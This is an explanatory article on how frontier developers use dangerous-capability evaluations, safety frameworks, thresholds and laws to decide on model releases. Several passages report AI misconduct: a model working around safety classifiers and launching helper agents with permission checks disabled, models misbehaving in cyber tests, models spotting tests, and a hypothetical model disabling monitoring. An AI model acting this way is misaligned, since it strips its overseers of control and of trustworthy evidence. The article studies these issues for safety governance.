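# Dangerous-capability evaluations and the decision to release a frontier AI model

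## What a release decision has to settle

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. Developers run them, mostly before release, on frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable at the time. The tests usually cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The results inform decisions about who may use a model and what protections it needs. The practice took shape in 2023, and many developers now have a safety framework, a published policy that sets out which safeguards each level of capability requires. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025.

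A developer's biologists may find in tests that a newly trained model answers questions about pathogens about as well as a specialist and catches errors in laboratory protocols. The developer could then release the model to anyone with an account, restrict access to organisations it has vetted, keep the model for its own staff, or decide that nobody should use it. The test results alone are not enough to decide among these options.

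The American company Anthropic faced such a choice in September 2026. In its *System Card* (2026), a document published with a model to report its tests and safeguards, the company judged that its new model could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It thought, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of the next level, at which a model could replace the experts whose scarcity holds back novel weapons.

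Anthropic then took two of the options at once. Anyone can use the model as Claude Fable 5.1, which has safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Vetted people and organisations can use it as Claude Mythos 5.1, with some of those blocks relaxed. Both products have identical weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, so the underlying model's ability cannot be the reason that one is fit for the public and the other only for vetted users. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the successor it released that November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

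A model kept in-house is still deployed, since employees and automated agents inside the company work with it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the overall risk from the company's models, covers unreleased models and describes a review that comes before internal use.

### Two routes to harm

A model that is good at biology could contribute to a disaster in two ways. A person may misuse it, for instance a would-be terrorist seeking help to grow a pathogen. Or the model may itself cause harm by acting against its developer's intentions while working on a task with access to computers or laboratory equipment. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes these two routes as misuse and misalignment. It sets aside damage from models that do important jobs badly, and broad social effects, which depend mostly on things outside the model.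 Anthropic built its first safety framework around the same two routes a few months later, in September 2023.

Each route to harm requires different evidence. For misuse, the developer needs to know whether a hostile person can access the dangerous capability, and for harmful action by the model, how the model behaves when nobody is attacking it. In its September system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in which its models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. Its monitoring of internal use also found cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or launching helper agents with permission checks disabled. Biology tests would not have revealed any of this behavior. The cases found through monitoring made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and in them the model was trying to finish the user's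 task.

### Four questions

The developer in the example has to determine what the model can do, what it tends to do, whether the safeguards hold, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. These questions are easy to confuse, partly because the same test session can help answer more than one of them.

Bengio and colleagues define capability as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, in specific conditions. The conditions matter because tools, prompts and computing time all change the result. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, a 2026 paper on safety assessment, describes a model as capable of something if it would usually succeed when it tried. To measure this underlying ability, testers often use a helpful-only model, a version with little or no training to refuse.

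Even a striking capability score only measures performance on a particular set of problems. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a programming model scores 23.8% on a virology test where human experts score 22.0%. The margin of error is about six points, so the model and the experts are tied. The test did not try to measure whether a novice could use such answers to make a weapon.

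Propensity is what a model tends to do when it has a choice. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes propensity from capability by noting that a model may know how to instruct somebody in making a bioweapon and still refrain. For the task of guiding a novice through making a known weapon, there are four possibilities, because a model may or may not be able to do it and may or may not tend to do it.

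| | Inclined to do it | Not inclined to do it |
|---|---|---|
| **Able** | The model helps whoever asks, or acts unprompted. Protection depends on controls outside the model. | Ordinary use is harmless. A determined person may still find a way to extract the help. |
| **Unable** | The model tries and fails. Better tools, or a more able successor with the same inclination, would change the picture. | This model adds little to this particular threat. |

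A good result on the biology tests puts the model in the top row but doesn't show which column it belongs in. General skill doesn't predict the column either. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models use simulated dangerous tools, compares models' safety scores with their ratings on a popular public leaderboard and finds a correlation of about 0.10, which is close to zero. This result covers only one leaderboard and one set of scenarios, but it gives little reason to hope that more capable models will also be more restrained.

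A release decision also depends on the model's safeguards, which here means any measures that lower the chance of harm, including refusal training, classifiers that screen requests and answers, vetted access, and monitoring. Two models may both be able to help with a dangerous task but disinclined to do so, while one sits behind well-tested filters and serves only vetted laboratories and the other is free to download. Users can retrain the downloadable model to remove its refusals, and its developer cannot recall it.

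Refusal training blurs the boundary between propensity and safeguard, because a trained habit of declining is both. Shevlane and colleagues counted resistance to malicious users among the things an alignment test should look for, while Anthropic describes its helpful-only version as one without any safeguards, which treats refusals as safeguards. Testers study propensity by watching what the model does in ordinary or tempting situations, but they test a safeguard by attacking it. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also separates the measurements by timing, with developers measuring maximum capability before adding safeguards and then testing the model again with them in place.

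Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, where risk means the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Tests can inform an estimate of residual risk, but they cannot determine how much of it a company or the public should accept. Bengio and colleagues observe that companies often set that tolerance implicitly, through their policies and practices. One way to make the reasoning explicit is to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The argument applies only to that use and setting, so a case for giving Mythos 5.1 to vetted biologists would not justify releasing it to the public.

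### Who tests and who decides

Most of the testing happens inside the company. Shevlane and colleagues thought nothing could replace this internal testing, because the company's researchers know the model's design and have deeper access to it than outsiders usually get. They suggested that a developer could also set up an internal safety body that is independent of the teams that build the models and reports directly to the company's leaders.

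A company's top executives tend to make the final decision on release. Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, quoted in the post *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a report on the model's capabilities went to the chief executive and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer, who together determined whether the model was safely short of the threshold and settled any questions about deployment. In April 2026 Anthropic also authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern Anthropic, to request outside review of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the board and the Trust must both approve the report when the company justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk, meaning how much a model adds to dangers that other models or technologies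 already pose.

Some outside evaluators test a model before release, with the developer's cooperation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested Mythos 5.1 this way on automating AI research. Anthropic lists such findings among the inputs to its launch decisions. Other outsiders review the evidence afterwards, using only what the developer chose to publish.

Government institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute also test models, and can draw on state expertise about weapons and cyberattacks. Testing a model does not itself give a government the power to stop it, and where governments have used that power, it has come from elsewhere. In an unusual case, Claude Mythos 5 became unavailable for a time in 2026. Anthropic restored access for a set of US organisations after the US government approved, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page describes the episode as a lifting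 of export controls. The developer, which stands to gain from the release, generally decides whether the risk is acceptable, and Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating that decision before release.

### The proposals of 2023

Developers already tested models for such things as bias and truthfulness. In May 2023, Shevlane and 20 co-authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, several universities and a handful of research institutes proposed adding tests for extreme risks, on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They listed nine dangerous capabilities to test for, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation, which is a model's ability to break out of its environment and keep copies of itself running. They also called for alignment evaluations, which test whether a model has a propensity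 to use its capabilities for harm.

The authors joined the two halves with a rule of thumb that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, *assuming* that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. To deploy such a model, developers would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance that it will behave as intended. A worrying capability result was therefore meant to prompt an inquiry into both. The authors expected alignment to be the harder half to evaluate. For example, a model's statement that it does not mind being shut down is little evidence of what it would do with a real opportunity to prevent it. They called evaluation necessary but not sufficient, and warned that too much faith in the results could lead companies to deploy risky models.

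The first safety frameworks followed that September. Anthropic's came out on the 19th and sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous organisms. A week later METR, then called ARC Evals, set out the general idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). METR said a developer should state which capabilities its current protections can handle, test for signs that a model is exceeding those capabilities, and be prepared to pause if protections cannot catch up. The developer should also let others verify that it keeps these commitments.

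METR's worked example, which is close to the decision at the start of this section, shows how the decision depends on the developer's protections once a model is found to have a dangerous capability. Suppose a model could guide a would-be terrorist through biology protocols in detail. The developer would have to ensure that no user, inside or outside the company, could get that help, and that nobody could steal the weights. If it could not ensure that users were unable to get the help, it should not deploy the model even internally. If it could not ensure that the weights were safe from theft, it should secure them as best it could and avoid developing further models with such capabilities until its security improved.

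### When inability was enough

For a given threat, severe harm requires that the model is able to contribute, that safeguards fail to stop it, and that either a person or a tendency in the model leads to that ability being used. Being confident that the model lacks the ability therefore nearly settles the release decision for that threat. If the model has the ability, the decision still depends on the other two conditions.

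In 2023 developers could say with confidence that their models could not cause serious harm. Anthropic placed its models at the second of its safety levels, which meant that they might produce instructions for a bioweapon, but the instructions were too unreliable to be useful or added nothing that a search engine could not supply. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a formal version of this position, known as an inability argument. The argument is that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried. The sketch divides that claim into capability red lines and offers evidence that the model has not crossed them. The paper presents the sketch as an illustration and does not claim that it is sound.

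Progress in the models undid much of this. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because testing could no longer rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons, though it had not shown that they would.

That ability is hard to regain because of the limits of testing. A test can show that a model does something, but if the model fails, the testers may only have missed the right approach. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from an international group of AI scientists, acknowledges that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. Its successor, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), treats the worst behaviour that testers find as a lower bound on the harm a model could do. With weak models, there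 was a wide gap between what testers found and what a weapon would require, so testers could underestimate a model without missing a dangerous capability. Near a threshold, that margin is much smaller. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, so a low score may now reflect how a model behaves when it detects a test, which makes it harder to separate what the model can do from what it tends to do.

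For the strongest models, developers can use the inability argument only for some threats. Anthropic accepts that Mythos 5.1 could help with known weapons, so its case for public release has to rest on safeguards there. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sketches such an argument, in which the developer tries to show that the model, with its safeguards on, does not raise the risk of a large-scale harm above a set threshold. Anthropic still argues that the model is not able enough to help with novel weapons, but it seems close to that level. In June 2026 Anthropic called the same finding for the earlier Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and it thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

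MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the later model, attributes most of the conclusion to exercises with human participants, in which the model failed to supply strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance. If a successor did well in those exercises, the case for releasing it would depend on the safeguards for novel weapons too.

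## Setting thresholds and saying what follows from them

### From a threat model to a threshold

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a safety framework calls for stronger safeguards or further analysis. To set one, a developer starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause a disaster, what steps they would need to take, and where they would get stuck without AI. The developer then works out how capable a model would have to be to get them past that point. Google DeepMind described much the same method when it introduced its framework in 2024. It traced the paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then looked for the minimum ability a model would need to help cause that harm.

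Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), for example, bases its threshold for novel weapons on a threat model in which a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes tries to cause a catastrophe at least as bad as COVID-19. Anthropic believes the main obstacle for such a team is that very few people, perhaps hundreds, have the necessary expertise. A model therefore crosses the threshold if it lets the team do the whole job, from design to dissemination, without recruiting one of those specialists. Anthropic measures this against a fixed baseline, a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. Without a fixed baseline, a developer could compare each model with the one before it and always find only a small difference.

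This wording dates from May 2026. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), in effect from April, a model met the threshold if it could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team with expert backing to make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. The May revision also counts events on the scale of COVID-19, but the model must now be able to replace a scarce expert, not just help significantly. Anthropic said the new wording better matches the threat it has in mind. The change can matter in practice. In June the company thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which sounds close to part of the April wording, but judged that the model did not meet the new threshold.

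The threat model also helps determine which safeguards matter. For known weapons, Anthropic worries about people with roughly an undergraduate science degree. There are many of them, and Anthropic thinks they are more likely to get dangerous help through a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats a model's refusals and filters, than through stolen weights. In May 2025, it therefore excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard covers. The argument is coherent, but Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month that the standard first took effect.

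Developers sometimes find that the threat behind a threshold is weaker than they had assumed. Anthropic's 2023 policy treated a model's ability to replicate and adapt autonomously as a trigger for stricter standards. In October 2024, the company changed this to a checkpoint that prompts more testing. It explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and no longer thought this level of ability warranted the stricter standard.

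In principle, a developer could derive a threshold from the amount of risk it is willing to accept. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten groups a year try to make a pathogen, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, and that a success would kill a million people. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year, and a model that tripled the chance of success would add 20,000. A developer willing to accept at most 1,000 additional deaths a year could allow the model to raise the chance of success by no more than a tenth of its original value. Every input is open to dispute, and nobody can observe such small probabilities directly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind define their thresholds in words such as "significantly" or "severe", which imply a judgement about how much risk is tolerable without stating it.

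Developers test at intervals, so they also need warning before a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic's first policy used a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in method. The company dropped the figure in 2024 because the science of evaluation could not yet support a precise one. Google DeepMind uses alert thresholds, which are test results indicating that a model may be nearing a critical level and needs closer assessment.

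### What crossing a threshold requires

Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as its current policy on 2 December 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* dates from April 2025, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is at version 3.1. Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon published the texts compared here in 2025. Meta issued a successor in 2026, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which also covers loss of control over a model.

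| Developer | Threshold | What the developer undertakes to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its existing protections, including classifiers, vetted access, attack testing and security for the weights |
| | Novel chemical or biological weapons | Apply protections at least that strong to a wider range of uses; identify the most worrying threat pathways and advise policymakers |
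| | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Report on the models' capabilities and propensities, its monitoring and the overall risk |
| | Automated research in key fields | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development, assess alignment and publish externally reviewed risk reports |
| OpenAI | High | Put sufficient safeguards in place before deployment |
| | Critical | Put sufficient safeguards in place during development as well |
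| Google DeepMind | Critical capability level | Make a safety case |
| Meta (2025) | High | Withhold release until mitigations bring the risk down to moderate |
| | Critical | Stop development |
| xAI (2025) | Numerical limits on harmful or dishonest answers | Keep the model within the limits, using safeguards where necessary |
| Microsoft (2025) | High or critical risk | Mitigate before deployment; pause if it cannot mitigate enough |
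| Amazon (2025) | Critical capability threshold | Withhold deployment until appropriate safeguards are in place |

OpenAI's two capability levels require safeguards at different stages. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High as an ability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical as one that could open unprecedented new routes. OpenAI may finish building a High model before its safeguards are ready, but may not deploy it until they are. It must control the risk from a Critical model during development, even if it never intends to release the model. This makes sense for a model that could do great damage if somebody stole it or if it acted on its own inside the company. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a Critical model as one that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person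 guiding each step.

A requirement that applies during development has to take effect while the evidence is still limited. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, describes stronger security for research environments and wider monitoring of models' written reasoning. At the time, the company had only preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model, Astra, might be Critical; it confirmed the designation in September. The monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI was also rewriting the framework after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a model evaluation, but in September it still judged Astra under the existing framework.

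OpenAI's rule is that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, so someone must decide what is sufficient. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across OpenAI, reviews the safeguards and recommends what to do. The company's top leadership makes the decision, overseen by a board committee, and can reject the group's advice. The group also depends on the staff who produce the assessments, whose position has been in dispute. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

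The limits in xAI's 2025 framework are unusual because they apply to a model's answers rather than its underlying ability. For instance, the model should answer fewer than one in twenty of a set of restricted biology and chemistry questions. Outsiders could check such a limit much more easily than a phrase like "significantly help". But the figure does not come from a threat model, and a model that refuses 96% of direct requests may still greatly help someone who has learned to get around the refusals.

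The frameworks also cover different dangers. OpenAI has a threshold for cyberattacks and Anthropic does not, although Anthropic blocks some cybersecurity work on its public models. GovAI noticed that version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework dropped radiological and nuclear risks without explanation, along with all references to cyber operations, which had been a capability under assessment but never a formal category. GovAI guessed that Anthropic may now think catastrophe from these sources unlikely. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025, saying it did not meet the company's criteria for severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz found this unconvincing and pointed out that the first version of OpenAI's framework had described a Critical level at which a model could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their interests. He argued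 that society may well need its own defences against persuasion, but that this does not relieve OpenAI of responsibility.

### Models below every threshold

Google DeepMind's framework defines tracked capability levels, which the company monitors, and critical capability levels, at which a model without mitigations could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company must make a safety case for any model that reaches a critical level. It considers a model's risk acceptable if the model is below every level.

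This rule is convenient, and reasonable for a weak model, but it is a capability audit because it draws a conclusion about risk directly from a finding about ability. That conclusion is right only if the levels cover every important danger and are low enough, and the tests have revealed what the model can do. The rule also has no obvious way to handle a model that falls slightly short of several levels but might be dangerous because of how its abilities combine, such as one that is fairly good at both hacking and acting unsupervised.

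A separate clause in the framework lets Google DeepMind consider evidence about a model's propensities. If a model is below every level but repeatedly disables monitoring when left to work alone, its risk is acceptable under the acceptability rule, but an assessor who used the propensity clause could reasonably disagree. The clause also doesn't require Google DeepMind to collect such evidence, so a reviewer should find out whether it ran any propensity tests on a model it cleared under the acceptability rule, and what it would have done about a bad result.

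One of Anthropic's thresholds takes propensity into account. Its category for misaligned AI covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets and some capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. Anthropic recommends that a developer of such a system make a strong argument that it will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The argument can rest mostly on the system's lack of ability while the risk is merely plausible. Once the risk is harder to rule out, Anthropic expects a combination of access limits, monitoring, ability tests and evidence that the model lacks a propensity to deceive or sabotage.

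### The promise to pause

Anthropic's earlier policies had a much stronger consequence than the current one. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Under that commitment, it would have to delay training or deployment if the safeguards weren't ready.

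The first version of the policy, from 2023, already let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor racing towards an imminent global catastrophe. The second version, from 2024, broadened this exception considerably, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Many readers still thought the promise was binding. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, concedes in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that it was easy to get that impression.

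Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped the commitment. It separates the plans Anthropic will follow whatever its competitors do from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. The two differ greatly for novel weapons. Anthropic recommends that even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to break a model's safeguards reliably or to steal its weights. It thinks this probably requires something like Security Level 4, a standard from the research organisation RAND aimed at attackers with the resources of a state. For itself, Anthropic promises protections "at least as strong" as those it already applies to known weapons, over a wider range of uses, and it could keep that promise without meeting its recommendation.

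Anthropic's main argument for the change is that a pause by one developer could leave the world less safe, because the danger to society depends on what all frontier developers do. If one company pauses to improve its safeguards while others continue with weak ones, the least careful companies set the pace of development, and the company that paused loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

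Anthropic also gave more practical reasons. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would be a clear public event that could persuade governments and other companies to act. But in biology, quick tests could no longer show whether the risk was low or high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the time such trials finish, more powerful models are available. A single company may also be unable to provide some of the protections envisaged for later levels. RAND considers its Security Level 5, meant to stop the most capable attackers, "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its later levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the purpose of the policy.

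The collective-action argument depends on what competitors would do if Anthropic stopped. If they carried on, a pause might sacrifice a lot and achieve little. GovAI pointed out that a pause could also change their behaviour, because it would be a credible signal that Anthropic thought the danger serious and could push governments and companies to act. A report in which Anthropic called the risk unacceptable but defended deployment anyway would not have the same effect. This was one reason GovAI's analysts, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, at first took a rather negative view of version 3.0. They thought dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks.

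They also worried that companies that had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's might weaken their own promises without adding anything in return, and that the new transparency measures rely mostly on Anthropic setting its own goals and judging its own progress. They argued that Anthropic could have made more promises that did not depend on competitors, such as minimum staffing for safety work or board approval before it deploys especially capable models. If collective action really was the problem, they added, the company should have been pushing harder for regulation.

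GovAI's analysts viewed Anthropic's decision to drop the commitment more favourably once they considered the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and honoured it, but it would have fallen behind. It could also have kept the commitment and used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it was not. GovAI preferred that Anthropic drop the commitment and explain why. The old policy had also discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, since the declaration could trigger costly safeguards or a pause. GovAI valued the new risk reports, especially their coverage of internal models, and the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of concrete but non-binding safety goals. Anthropic had not lowered any protection already in place. The loss also seemed smaller to the analysts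 because they had doubted from the start that Anthropic would really pause.

If nobody expected Anthropic to keep the old promise, there is also less reason to trust the new ones. GovAI accepted that some people had lost trust, and its final judgement depended on how Anthropic carried out the policy and how other companies responded.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that cross its threshold for automated research, whose definition is disputed. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions match theirs. Neither promise applies when the evidence about competitors is unclear, which may be most of the time, or when a model crosses only a biological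 threshold. Anthropic also promises to make a serious effort to match any clearly better safeguard that a competitor has adopted at similar or lower cost, but not necessarily to delay while it does so.

Since April 2026 the policy has also stated that Anthropic would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that in November the company delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to secure the weights and improve alignment. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said that no security incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company might extend the delay if its progress by January was unsatisfactory. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances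 the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

So a company without a binding promise can still slow down, and in this case its shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. The slowdown is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do under pressure, because the company chose its length and can choose when to end it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejected a general halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The essay also partly answers GovAI's complaint about regulation by proposing federal laws on risk assessment, testing and auditing, resident outside evaluators, and the pace of development.

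### Measuring risk against competitors

Anthropic's collective-action argument leads naturally to judging a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what already exists. This approach is sound in some cases. If a free model with no safeguards already gives the same help with weapons, withholding a similar model may protect nobody.

If every developer reasons this way, each of five companies could truthfully call its own addition to the danger small while the total grew. A developer that uses its competitors' latest models as the baseline also loosens its own standard each time a competitor releases a dangerous one. Anthropic's fixed 2023 baseline for novel weapons prevents this loosening when the company decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, but not when it later decides whether to go ahead.

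Anthropic has set conditions for that later decision. If it concludes that the absolute risk across the industry is high, and justifies going ahead partly because its own marginal contribution to that risk is small, it must explain how its capabilities and safeguards compare with its competitors' and how the comparison affected its judgement. It must also set out the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It has promised to acknowledge significant absolute risk even where its own share is limited. These conditions let critics see the reasoning, but they do not set a limit on the risk.

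OpenAI has a narrower version, under which it may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and satisfy itself that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Meta's 2025 framework builds the comparison into its thresholds. Its critical level covers models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a model that offered only help people could already get elsewhere would not reach it, however dangerous that help was.

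### What the law adds

A company can rewrite a voluntary framework, as Anthropic did five times between February and July 2026. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, attaches some legal consequences to these frameworks. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, apply safeguards, use outside assessors and manage the risks of internal use. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

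When one of these companies releases a new frontier model, it also has to publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risk and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. It must send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. The act does not let any official block a release because the model seems too dangerous.

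A promise in a developer's published safety policy does not necessarily become a legal duty under SB 53. Anthropic meets its obligations under the law through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and states that its Responsible Scaling Policy uses "catastrophic risk" in a plain sense rather than a statutory one. Anyone checking whether the company has broken the law would therefore need to start with the Frontier Compliance Framework.

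New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar design. Large developers must publish and follow a framework, and must report safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill the legislature first passed would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed that ban.

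At the federal level, companies made voluntary commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026. Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due. The accord gives the government no power to stop a release.

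The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The code's safety and security chapter requires developers to define levels of risk in advance, decide whether the risk from their model is acceptable, and not go ahead if it isn't. They must base the levels on the model's capabilities and may also consider its propensities. They must also send the EU's AI Office their framework and a report on each model, normally before release, and generally have to bring in independent evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, though the act still applies to it.

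Developers do not need the AI Office's approval to release a model. Since August 2026, however, the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require the developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, restrict the model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. It can fine a company that does not comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are better suited to limiting a model's availability after release than to preventing the release, and even a recall may come too late if anyone can download the model's weights.

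## Running the capability tests

Once a developer has written down a capability threshold, it has to determine whether a new model crosses it. The test requires a safe task that resembles the dangerous one, a version of the model that will attempt the safe task, and a score, chosen beforehand, that would change the verdict. Small changes to any of these can change the result.

### From a harm pathway to a task

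The developer starts from its threat model and picks a step that few people have the skill to do. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a Frontier Model Forum report on industry practice, calls such a step a bottleneck. For example, if experts believe that novices attempting a biological attack would mostly fail at the laboratory work, the developer can test whether the model enables novices to do that work. If it clearly doesn't, the developer can conclude that the obstacle remains.

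This saves a great deal of work when the experts know where people get stuck, but they don't always know. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) put 153 novices in a real laboratory. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard, because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the participants without AI managed it. Far more people failed to assemble DNA than the researchers had predicted.

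A threat simulation depends less on such guesses. People attempt a long stretch of the pathway, some with the model and some without, and the testers compare their success. This costs much more than testing a single bottleneck. If a model is well behind the frontier and scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than one already judged safe to release, the Frontier Model Forum thinks the developer can usually stop testing after this comparison of scores.

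Testers can't ask volunteers to make a pathogen, so they need a harmless substitute task that requires similar skills. Hong and colleagues used a harmless virus. A poor substitute can make the score meaningless. One test that Anthropic uses measures whether a model can design DNA that works and also passes the screening checks of companies that sell DNA. The automatic grader may reject some working designs and accept some that wouldn't work, and Anthropic intends to drop the test.

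### Which version, and how hard to push it

A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will fail a dangerous-capability test by refusing, even if it could do the task. Anthropic therefore ran its known-weapons tests and its exercises with human experts largely on an earlier, helpful-only snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.1. It ran its automated novel-weapons tests, which resemble ordinary computational biology, on the final version.

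The helpful-only snapshot still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks. Anthropic also suspects that the snapshot's scientific judgement was somewhat worse than the released model's, which is a problem because poor judgement became one of the main reasons for the final verdict. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a cleaner comparison. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, tested several configurations of the same OpenAI model, including an unreleased one without biological safeguards, so that it could attribute differences between them to the safeguards.

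The testers then try to get the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model studies a set of RNA sequences with measured scores, predicts the scores of others and designs new sequences that should score highly. In the first condition, each model had two hours of tool use and a limit of a million tokens, the chunks of text that models process. In the second, it had 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports from an older model's attempts. Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure in the second condition, so testing it only in the first would have understated its capability.

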